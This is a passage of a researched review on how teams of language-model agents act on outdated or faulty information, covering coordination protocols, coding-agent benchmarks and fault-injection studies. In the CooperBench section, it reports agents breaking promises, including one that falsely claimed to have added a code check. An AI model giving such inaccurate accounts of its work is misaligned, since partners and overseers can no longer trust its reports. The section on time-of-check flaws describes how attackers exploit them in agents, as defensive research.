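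Raising the limit on engineers from two to eight also increased the share of tests passed, from 38.2% to 69.7%. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total running time stayed at about 13 hours. In a second benchmark, where agents had to write the code for published machine-learning papers, STORM's advantage was much smaller. With Sonnet, STORM scored 74.1, compared with 72.7 for separate copies and 68.7 for a single agent.

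### Logging reads, sending notices and holding back effects

STORM tracks what an agent has read because the agent uses STORM's file editor. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper from a month before the one on the five levels, does this tracking on the server instead. The server logs every request an agent makes for a shared record and the version it received. When the agent tries to save its work, the server compares every logged version with the current one. The agent only has to make ordinary web requests, so it needs no special code.

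In Khan's example, two agents read that the project uses PostgreSQL, then one writes a database migration and the other writes tests. A third agent switches the project to SQLite. Without a check, the first two would finish work for the wrong database. The S-Bus server rejects their work, and they start again from the new description.

S-Bus blocked every outdated write in tests with 427,308 conflicts. But blocking outdated writes did not always improve the results. When each agent wrote its own record, a judging model found the final work coherent in every run, whether or not the agents had read outdated information. When all the agents wrote to a single document, the results contradicted themselves in 100% of runs with the check and 85.6% without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed. Without it, last-write-wins discarded most contributions,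 which also removed some of the contradictions. For a shared document, Khan recommends having agents write in turn.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) starts with the number of tokens agents process to stay up to date. If five agents each receive an 8,192-token plan at every one of 50 steps, they process about two million tokens, most of them unchanged text. Processor designers solved a similar problem long ago. When one processor changes a value, the others receive a notice that their copies are invalid, and each fetches the new value only if it needs it. In a simulation of four agents, this approach cut the tokens used for sharing by 84 to 95%. The simulation used no language models, and its agents chose documents at random.

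The protocol is also supposed to limit how many steps an agent can take on outdated information, but the published specification does not establish this. It subtracts a document's version number from the agent's step count and does not limit repeated reads. Five reads in a row would therefore exceed Parakhin's limit of three even if nothing had changed. Parakhin may have checked a different specification from the published one.

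Parakhin describes leases that give an agent the exclusive right to write for 30 seconds by default. On slow cloud machines, where responses sometimes took more than 20 seconds, the lease could run out while the model was still generating, and the system then discarded a valid write. Parakhin had no principled way to choose the time limit. Letting an agent renew its lease while generating would avoid most of these losses, but it would block other agents for longer.

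Atomix and CodeCRDT address other parts of the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues divide each tool call in Atomix into four events: execution, sealing, a check that earlier work on the same resource has progressed far enough, and settlement, when any held-back message goes out. Khan places the strongest version of Atomix at level 3, though only by informal comparison. In CodeCRDT, agents claim items on a shared list, and Pugachev shows that no two agents get the same item. This prevents duplicate work, but an agent can still complete its item using outdated code. Khan places CodeCRDT at level 0 but warns against reading that as a poor grade, because CodeCRDT is meant to make all copies agree, which the levels don't measure.

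### The gap between check and use in a single agent

An agent working alone can still act on stale information if a person or another program changes something after the agent checks it, while the agent is thinking. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and attackers exploit it by making the change deliberately. The Enactor's one-time check in the Amazon outage had the same weakness.

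*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for such flaws in the 66 tasks from an existing security benchmark that needed at least two tool calls. The tasks involved banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged.

They tried three defenses with GPT-4o, each at a different stage:

- **Rewriting the user's request.** A model rephrased the request to encourage a fresh check immediately before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
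- **Watching for risky pairs of tools.** GPT-4o marked in advance which pairs of calls could be dangerous, and a monitor looked for them. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent really made.
- **Combining two tools into one.** The check and the action ran together, with no pause for the model to think. In Slack, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

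With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three in a set of 66 tasks. The researchers counted opportunities for a harmful change and did not measure actual harm.

The shorter gap is the most promising result. For a fact that changes at random once every ten minutes on average, the formula from the first section gives a risk of 0.28% for a 1.70-second gap and about 0.01% for a 0.07-second gap. An attacker who can choose when to act is harder to stop, because even a short gap leaves an opening. Combining tools works only if a program can make the decision between them. "Book the room if it is free" can be a single operation, but "read the complaint and decide whether to issue a refund" needs the model's judgment, so the final tool would have to check again that the complaint and the order haven't changed.

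*Mind the Gap* appears to have been the first study devoted to this flaw in language-model agents. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

### What version checks miss

An agent can bypass the counter by changing a file with a shell command or a short script instead of STORM's file editor. STORM detects such changes only afterwards and can't prevent them, so two agents running automatic formatters over the same files could still overwrite each other's work.

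A check on individual records can also miss a newly added record. Khan acknowledges this limit in S-Bus, and it matters for cases like the canary missing from the repair agent's list. Such a list needs its own version number, which goes up whenever somebody adds or removes an entry.

A write can be wrong even when every file it is based on is current. In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, agents had changed files outside their assignment, or several agents had changed the same file. Each edit passed the version check, but the edits did not work together. The check also rejects edits that do not conflict, such as two agents' changes to unrelated functions in one file. Tracking smaller pieces of a file would reduce these false rejections, but the positions of the pieces shift after every edit.

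The hardest gap to close is in tracking what an agent remembers. In S-Bus's main workload, agents had requested only 26.1% of the records they referred to in a step during that step. The rest came from earlier in the conversation. Keeping the log for the whole session raised its coverage to 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used. But agents often named records they had not used. A judging model classified 32% of their claims as false, and a human checker classified 49% as false. Allowing for this, Khan estimates that the log covers less than 70% of the reads that influenced the work.

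A session log still can't include a fact that never passed through the server. If a user types "the trip is on 14 June", or another agent mentions the date in a message, the flight agent can book that date without opening the trip record. The agent then has no version number for the check to compare. If the message also carried the record's identifier and version, the receiver's software could add them to the log. S-Bus also has a mode in which agents declare which records they relied on. Agents tend to name too many, which would cause unnecessary rejections, but that is a safer error than leaving one out.

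## Coding agents that share one project

The agents that used STORM edited one live set of files. In most teams of coding agents, each agent instead has its own copy of the project and merges its changes into the shared version later. Git, the usual version-control program, supports this with clones (full copies) and branches (separate lines of changes). An agent working in its own copy can't overwrite another agent's unfinished edit, and the files it reads stay the same while it reasons. However, its copy is out of date as soon as another agent merges.

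### A merge that succeeds and a program that fails

To merge two branches, Git compares each one with the last version they had in common. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to whoever is merging. This prevents most lost updates, but Git compares only text and doesn't track which parts of a program depend on each other.

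Suppose a shop's program has a function `total(price, quantity)`. Agent A adds a tax rate to the function and corrects every call to it in its own copy. Meanwhile, agent B writes a new file that calls the function in its old form. The merged project contains this code:

```python
# prices.py, changed by agent A
def total(price, quantity, tax_rate):
    return price * quantity * (1 + tax_rate)

# invoice.py, added by agent B
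from prices import total

print(total(400, 2))
```

Git merges the two branches without a conflict because they changed different files. But `invoice.py` then stops with the error `total() missing 1 required positional argument: 'tax_rate'`. Each agent's tests could pass before the merge because neither branch contained both changes.

An error message is the better outcome here. If agent A had changed the function to return cents, `invoice.py` would run without an error and charge 80,000 euros for an 800-euro order. Only a test that runs the merged code and checks the amount would catch this. STORM's version check would have rejected agent B's outdated work, whereas with separate copies the problem goes unnoticed until the merge or later.

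*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, with a third agent running tests on code already out of date, and notes that a branch can fall hundreds of saved changes behind the main version.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 652 tasks in which two coding agents share one project. Each agent is given a different feature to add to a real open-source library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they usually affect the same code. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each group of features to confirm that the features were compatible.

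Each agent works in its own copy, cannot see its partner's, and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time. When both have finished, the benchmark merges their work, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

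| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper's abstract gives 30%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.) On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. The larger teams presumably also had more features to complete, so coordination problems may not explain the whole drop.

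Messages made almost no difference to the average final success rate, which was 17.1% with them and 17.6% without, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. They did reduce conflicts. Before any conflict clean-up, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without, but the clean-up removed that advantage.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents used messages to settle who would edit which lines, but not what the code should do. In one failed task, the agents kept to separate line ranges but never discussed which parameter values to use. The researchers may have contributed to this by repeatedly telling agents to agree on exact line ranges and avoid merge conflicts, while giving no comparable advice about agreeing on how the two features should fit together.

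### How many of the failures came from timing?

The benchmark delivered messages immediately, and the receiving agent saw them at its next step, so a slow network caused none of the failures. Agents could still send messages too late, and Khatua and colleagues report that some arrived after the partner had made its decision. The agents also couldn't see each other's code, so an agent's knowledge of its partner's work was only as recent as the last message about it.

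The researchers examined 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause. In 42%, an agent received a clear account of its partner's work but acted as if that work did not exist. In one case, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and agent B said where its code would go. Agent A then proceeded as though that code would not be there. A faster message would not have helped, because agent A failed to understand the information it had received.

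In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. The report was false from the start, so a freshness check would have accepted it, even though the error can look like stale information to the partner. The partner needed evidence, such as a copy of the changed lines.

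The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication. When one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, both agents continued on assumptions that might not have matched. Most timing failures probably belong in this group, which also includes messages too vague to be useful at any time. About a quarter is therefore a rough upper limit for the share caused by late or missing messages, although with only 50 runs, the group's true share could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The first group may also include some timing failures, because an agent that wrote its code before its partner's plan arrived might appear to have ignored the plan. To tell the difference, a reviewer would have to compare the plan's arrival time with the agent's edits.

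Some evidence suggests that early messages help. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 52% otherwise. But CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, a later analysis from the same project, found that pairs that declared early who owned which part had conflicts more often than the others (81% compared with 71%). The later teams had a different structure, and agents may be more likely to declare ownership when they expect an overlap. Both results are correlations, so they don't establish what would happen if the same message arrived earlier.

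### Sixteen agents and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, exchanged no messages and had no manager. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

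To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` to the shared project. Git rejects uploads from a copy that lacks the latest changes, so if two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to download the other's file first and then chose a different task. After finishing, an agent downloaded the other agents' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim. A new session then started with a fresh copy. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

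By a rough estimate, each agent in Carlini's project had to merge its work with about 15 sessions of changes it had not seen. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, so if all 16 agents worked continuously, a session lasted a little under three hours, and the other 15 agents would each have finished about one session in that time. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, and Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block such changes. Outdated copies of the code may have caused some of these breakages, but ordinary programming mistakes could have caused them too.

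As Carlini describes them, the claim files also had no expiry time. One agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. If an agent did that while holding a claim, the others would avoid a task that nobody was doing. A lease would eventually expire and release the task.

A more serious problem arose when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test or small program. The kernel was one large job, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

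Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the randomly chosen files. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Because the selections were random, agents found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel. They later also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

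### From dozens of agents to a thousand

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the programming language Lean. One researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues designed so that many people's agents could contribute to one proof (*Prove2Me*, 2026).

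Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent can split a statement further, and other agents can query the graph to find pieces that are ready to work on. Each statement and its proof are in a separate file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. The agents therefore get the project's current state from a shared record instead of piecing it together from old messages.

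In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents but without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. Each agent had its own Git branch, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted to the main version. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database. Such a database can prevent two agents from claiming the same task if each claim succeeds only when the task has no owner. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first proof, but Anthropic gave the agents 47 smaller results that the earlier team had already proved.

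Proofs avoid much of the trouble in the invoice example. Agents can use a result without knowing its proof, so another agent can rewrite that proof without affecting them. Martin and colleagues also fixed the 60 main statements, and the definitions those statements use, before the run began. If an agent changed a smaller result, Lean would reject any proof that the change broke. Ordinary software rarely has such complete checks, and its functions often change during a project. The run is therefore good evidence that 1,000 agents can share claims and finished work, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with changing code.

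### Have newer models closed the gap?

In May 2026, the benchmark's developers reran the whole set of tasks with GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) gives success rates of 56% for one agent and 51% for two, a much smaller gap than the 20 points for GPT-5 in January. But the new pairs could also see each other's code through a shared Git repository. A comparison on 50 tasks included pairs that had only messages:

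| Arrangement | 50 tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents with shared Git | 56% | 51% |
| Leader and member with a shared task list and scratchpad | 62% | 61% |

Pairs that could only exchange messages still solved about half as many tasks as a single agent. Du and colleagues found the same with Claude Opus 4.6, where pairs solved 13 of 47 tasks and a single agent solved 26. Newer models have therefore improved individually, but the gap remains when they can only exchange messages. Most of the improvement in May seems to come from agents seeing each other's code. The samples are too small to show whether a pair with shared Git does better than one agent. In another run of the 50 tasks, a single agent solved 27 and a pair with shared Git solved 25.

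The developers also removed the leader-and-member team's tools one at a time. Without the scratchpad, where the agents shared their code, the number of tasks solved fell from 31 to 15. Without the task list, it fell to 20. Removing a set of formal request-and-reply commands raised it to 35, and on the full benchmark those commands made almost no difference to success. They took extra time because the leader kept asking its partner to mark tasks as done. Such an acknowledgment confirms a task's status but not whether the two pieces of code work together. The developers also switched off a tool for automatic updates, but it had never run with the agent program they used, so the test doesn't show whether automatic updates help.

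Exchanging code can cause problems of its own. With shared Git, 32% of pairs ended with identical code. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying each other's changes until one feature was lost. That can't be true in every case, because 51% of pairs succeeded and only 13% merged cleanly. In many of the pairs that didn't merge cleanly, at least one agent must have combined both features before the final merge.

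Merging code, rather than writing individual features, was the main difficulty for the leader-and-member teams. The leader spent a median of more than two minutes combining the work after its partner had finished, but 87% of these teams' failures still involved code that could not be merged or loaded, so no tests ran.

The benchmark is a hard case because in 91% of its tasks, the reference solutions for the two features involve almost entirely the same files. A sensible manager might give both features to one agent. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Broken tasks would lower all scores, but they should not greatly change the ratio between the scores for one agent and for two.

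Results from other tests are mixed. In *TeamBench* (2026), where agents had separate roles, a team with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher than a single agent. The gain was only two points with the stronger Opus 4.7, and with GPT-5.4 Mini the team scored four points lower.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents building a fantasy game over 12 hours. Groups using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but merged few of their changes. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. That precaution would not have prevented the invoice error. Only agents using Sonnet 5 edited the same files and merged most of their changes. All the groups produced poor games. Similar agents also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment,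 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that separate agents for each user also produced worse results than one agent serving everyone, on tasks such as a group food order. Blocking an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task. Software can enforce this simple freshness check without relying on the agent to remember it.

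Enforcement also helped in software projects. Du and colleagues gave new teams a set of working rules that earlier agents had developed, such as requiring a review and current test results before merging a change to a shared interface. The new teams' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Because the rules covered much more than outdated code, fresher information can explain only part of that gain.

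## Delaying, dropping and altering messages: a study of 29,000 agent runs

In the coding experiments, late or missing messages were hard to separate from misunderstandings and broken promises. Fault injection, which means deliberately delaying, dropping or altering messages, makes this easier because the same team of agents can do the same task with and without the fault. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used fault injection in more than 29,000 runs for *When Messages Go Wrong* (October 2026), which they describe as the first study devoted to communication faults between language-model agents.

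### Three layouts and three points for faults

The agents worked on 100 tasks from five domains. Three domains came from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites: an online shop, an administration site and a discussion forum modeled on Reddit. The fourth was SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in open-source software, and the fifth was TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. The researchers built three team layouts in AutoGen, a framework for agents that exchange messages:

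- In the sequential layout, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent.
- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- In the flat layout, the agents work as in the sequential one, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the decision agent.

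The flat layout is the sequential one with a second path for evidence. Each layout ran with three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers introduced faults at three points: the request that tells the worker what to do, the observation returned by a website or tool, and the final handoff of the worker's evidence to the verifier or supervisor. They did not tamper with the opening assignment, because losing it could keep the team from starting.

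The main experiment used six faults. One removed the request. The other five affected the final handoff: the interception software dropped it, made it miss its deadline, cut out part of it, altered its content or replayed an old message. Every combination of task, layout and model ran three times with each fault and three times with messages passing through the same software unchanged, for a total of 18,900 runs. In 318 of the 16,200 runs with a planned fault, the fault never took effect, which left 15,882 faulted runs to analyze. Another 5,400 runs tested lost and altered observations, and smaller experiments covered network disturbances and protections.

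### How a slow network looks to an agent

In 3,780 of the runs, Zhou and colleagues studied how disturbances in the underlying network appear to the receiving agent. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Irregular delays split evenly between the two. These percentages depend on whether the delay is longer than the receiver's time limit. If a message takes 12 seconds, a receiver with a 15-second limit gets it late, while one with a 10-second limit times out.

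Different faults also produced the same symptom. Lost packets, temporary partitions, reset connections and several other faults all caused timeouts, so a timeout alone is a poor guide to whether an agent should wait, resend or escalate.

The researchers recorded no symptom in 36% of the disturbed runs. Damaged or duplicated packets never reached an agent as altered or duplicate messages. Agents did receive duplicates when software retried a request, as Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument predicts. The altered messages in the main experiment therefore probably represent mistakes in the agents' software, such as attaching a result to the wrong task, more than network damage.

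### Which failures were silent

Of the 15,882 faults, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The rate ranged from 73.4% for missed deadlines to 85.5% for partial messages. The researchers deliberately put a fault in each of these runs, so the rate doesn't show how often agent systems fail in normal use. If one run in 200 had such a fault, about 0.4% of all runs would fail because of it.

Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if nothing rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault occurred. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent.

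| Fault | What the receiver gets | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|---|
| Partial handoff | A readable message without some of the evidence | 76.2% |
| Altered handoff | A readable message with wrong content | 26.3% |
| Replayed handoff | An old message | 10.0% |
| Lost request | Nothing | 2.3% |
| Lost handoff | Nothing | 0% |
| Missed deadline | A timeout | 0% |

About a third of all failures lacked complete records, so the overall share of silent failures could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of those were silent, to 48%, if all of them were. The order of the faults is more reliable than the total because it has a simple explanation. A missing message prevents some step of the work from proceeding, while the next agent carries on with a message it can read.

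The low figure for replayed messages may be partly due to their format. Each message in the study's model has an identifier, a round number, a version and a time, which software can use to recognize an old message. Agents that exchange plain text would have less information for recognizing old messages.

Noticing an outdated message usually didn't save the task. Rejecting the message is of little use if the team can't get the current one. In the sequential layout, only 3.3% of runs with a fault succeeded, and replays made up about a sixth of those runs. Even if every success had come from a replay, only about 20% of replays would have succeeded.

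The main experiment left out two timing problems that matter in practice: late messages that an agent still accepts, and facts that another agent or user changes while the team is reasoning. The zero result for missed deadlines therefore doesn't show that agents always notice outdated information. None of the six faults reproduces the canary case, where a correct reading went out of date after it arrived.

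### Why a lost observation can be harmless and a lost handoff fatal

The effect of losing a message depended on whether a later step could get the same information. This was clearest in the administration tasks. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash on tasks it completed in the matching clean runs.

| Layout | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost final handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
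| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker repeatedly calls a tool and reads the result. If it is adding up orders from several pages and the third page fails to arrive, it can open that page again. But after it sends the total and stops, no agent reopens the pages, so if the total is lost, the task ends without it.

The recorded runs support this explanation. In the sequential and hierarchical layouts, Zhou and colleagues followed 110 DeepSeek runs that lost an observation. In 82 of them, the team later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. In the 110 matching runs that lost the final handoff instead, no agent made another tool call after the loss.

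Losing a message early in a run can be harmful. In the forum, software and office tasks, no run succeeded after losing a request or an observation, and the researchers found no later step that fetched the information again. Designers can therefore look for dangerous messages in advance by checking whether a later step would obtain the same information if a message were lost.

### What a second path adds

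Across all six faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Its advantage came almost entirely from faults in the final handoff. Compared with the sequential layout, it raised success by about 66 percentage points when that message was lost and by 42 when it was altered. For lost requests and observations, the difference was less than one point. The flat layout's second path starts only after the worker has finished its evidence, so an earlier fault affects both paths.

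The 50-point gap is partly a product of the experiment, because five of the six faults affected the final handoff. If messages were equally likely to be lost at each of the three points, the flat layout's advantage would be about 22 points. The main experiment also never disturbed the copy sent along the second path, but in a real system a network fault might well affect both paths at once.

A second path mostly removed visible failures. In matched runs with complete records, moving from the sequential to the flat layout cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. An operator who counted only visible failures would see an 80% drop and could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved, even though over half of the remaining failures were silent.

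Changing the model helped much less than changing the layout. Across 1,408 comparable cases, switching between the three models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

The best layout may depend on the kind of fault. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested agents that made mistakes in their own replies, and found a hierarchical structure the most resilient. Its performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In that hierarchy, two agents below the leader also exchanged messages with each other, whereas the supervisor in Zhou's version relied on a single worker. Knowing how many independent routes a fact can take to the agent that needs it is more informative than knowing that a layout is labelled "hierarchical".

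### Resending, checking and reading again

In 1,098 further runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first protects actions by resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and rereads the information from its source if it isn't.

| Fault | Success without protection | Protection that helped | Success with it |
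|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Resending | 100% |
| Duplicate message | 0% | Duplicate suppression | 100% |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | Evidence check and fresh reading | 100% |
| Evidence with the wrong identity | 50.0% | Evidence check and fresh reading | 100% |
| Replayed old message | 100% | None needed | 100% |

Of the 106 failures without protection, the first protection prevented 72 and the second prevented the other 34. The percentages imply 36 runs for each fault, so even with no failures in those runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The replay test doesn't show whether the protections work against old messages, because the unprotected teams completed every task. Replays usually led to failure in the main experiment, so harder tasks would have made this test more useful.

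If the evidence in a message is wrong, reading the website or database again may correct it, but resending the message repeats the error. Reading the source again may also correct stale information, while a resent report is even older on arrival than the first copy was.

The check also eliminated errors that did not show in the final results. In one flat-layout test, the unprotected teams completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence and the second path happened to make up for it. With the check, no agent accepted incorrect evidence. In a separate test on forum tasks, the check raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was partial and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Runs without faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the check removed all of the measurable harm.

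Reading again only after a failed check, rather than every time, saved two web requests in each clean run, or 15.4% of the total in the sequential layout and 13.3% in the flat one, with no loss of success. But this approach works only if the check detects the problem. A completeness check would pass a complete report that had gone out of date, so a system meant to catch stale information also has to compare versions or times.

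The researchers then extended the fault to more of the messages until the protections stopped working. Each figure is the number of successful runs out of 18.

| Messages the fault reached | Sequential, without and with protection | Flat, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| First handoff and the replacement evidence | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every path for evidence | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

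When the fault affected every path, neither layout could recover, even though the agents' actions on the website still succeeded. An agent in that position should stop and ask for help, but the study measured only whether the task succeeded, so a team that did this would have scored no better than one that passed on bad evidence.

### Does a failure mean a wrong answer?

Some runs counted as failures even though their answers were right. For tasks that depend on evidence, Zhou and colleagues could also require the expected evidence to arrive. In one forum run, the final handoff lost three required fields, but the verifier accepted it. The run counted as a silent failure, although the team's answer matched the expected one.

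This rule is reasonable because an answer without evidence may be right by luck, and somebody who has to approve a payment needs to see what the answer is based on. But a reader who mistakes the failure rates for rates of wrong answers will think the agents were wrong more often than they were.

The software tasks suggest that the effect could be large. In the flat layout, 100% of runs with partial evidence failed, compared with 3.1% of runs with altered evidence. In both cases, the second path also carried an undisturbed copy to the decision agent. It is hard to see why missing text would ruin every repair when false text ruined hardly any, so the evidence rule probably decided many of these results. The shopping tasks showed the opposite pattern, with failure rates of 99.6% for altered evidence and 53.0% for partial evidence. In those tasks, the agent could complete its action on the website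 before the fault changed the evidence used to judge the run.

This matters most for the silent failures, because partial messages account for 69.6% of them. A rule based only on the answer might give a silent-failure rate much lower than 20.7%.

The unprotected teams also did not resend lost messages, although network software has done this for decades. In the protection experiment, resending rescued every run that lost a message. The near-total failure after a lost handoff therefore shows how a pipeline behaves without retries, and a well-built pipeline should do far better.

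The study's three models were also small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest of 2026, so the finding that the choice of model hardly matters may not extend to better ones. A stronger model might notice a missing field or an implausible number. It still couldn't use evidence it never received, but it could request it if the software allowed.

### Why other tests found communication faults almost harmless

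Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *MAS-FIRE*. They injected 15 types of fault into three agent systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that communication faults did the least damage. On their main measure, systems with communication faults still completed over 93% of the tasks they had completed without a fault. On the same measure, Zhou's sequential and hierarchical teams still completed only about 3%.

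The two studies used different faults. Jia and colleagues' communication faults sent messages back to their sender, flooded an agent with copies or delivered messages to agents that didn't need them, but none delayed or lost a message. Only one of the three systems, the programming team MetaGPT, had a messaging component where the researchers could inject these faults. It already filtered out duplicates and irrelevant messages using fixed rules, which can't supply a missing message.

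The studies agree that losing information from messages does less harm when agents have a second way to get it. MetaGPT keeps its messages in a shared pool, where agents can look up what an earlier message left out. When Jia and colleagues removed critical information, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes, while Camel, in which two agents pass information directly to each other, kept about 67%.

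The researchers also found larger differences between models. When they inserted false facts, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-5, the stronger model, did far worse when its instructions were bad. In Table-Critic, a judge agent normally checks the answers. When the researchers told the judge to trust the answers unconditionally, the system kept 6% of its successes with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the instruction more faithfully. A prompt that tells agents to treat other agents' reports as reliable could similarly discourage a capable model from checking whether a report is still current.

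Single agents can cope well with timeouts if they can retry. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) injected faults into the tools of agents that booked travel, managed calendars and handled orders. When temporary timeouts were the only fault, the agents passed 79 of 80 tests (98.75%). In Zhou's experiment, 73.4% of missed deadlines led to failure. Gupta's agents could call the tool again, while Zhou's unprotected teams did not resend the message. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the tasks and models also differed.

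Gupta also included stale data, but only mixed with other faults. At the setting used in the experiments, stale data would have affected about 2.6% of tool calls, too few to show its effect separately. The agents used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models.

Other tests support the finding that readable but faulty information causes more trouble than an explicit error. AgentChaos (2026), a tool that injects faults into the replies agents get from their model provider, lowered success rates by up to 50 percentage points. Shortened and empty replies spread through the systems without triggering an alarm, and attempts to diagnose shortened replies were correct only 4.3% of the time. According to the project's *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the tool covers 65 fault settings, five agent systems and four models. Because these faults occur between an agent and its model,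 they don't directly test messages between agents.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in single agents. Averaged over five combinations of model and agent design, the agents passed about 92% of tests in which a tool openly failed, but only 48% of those in which the tool returned poor data. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave models 275 records of agent runs, most with an injected fault, and asked which fault had occurred and where. Accuracy was low, but improved for some faults when the model also saw a matching normal run, so developers would benefit from keeping records of successful runs for comparison.

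A team can run such tests on its own pipeline. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) provides a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool records normal and disturbed runs in the same format, but for now the user has to compare them.

### MAST does not measure timing

Fault injection shows what a fault does, but not how common it is. For that, people often turn to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They examined runs from seven agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) distinguishes MAST, which is based on observed failures, from MAS-FIRE, which injects faults to see what breaks.

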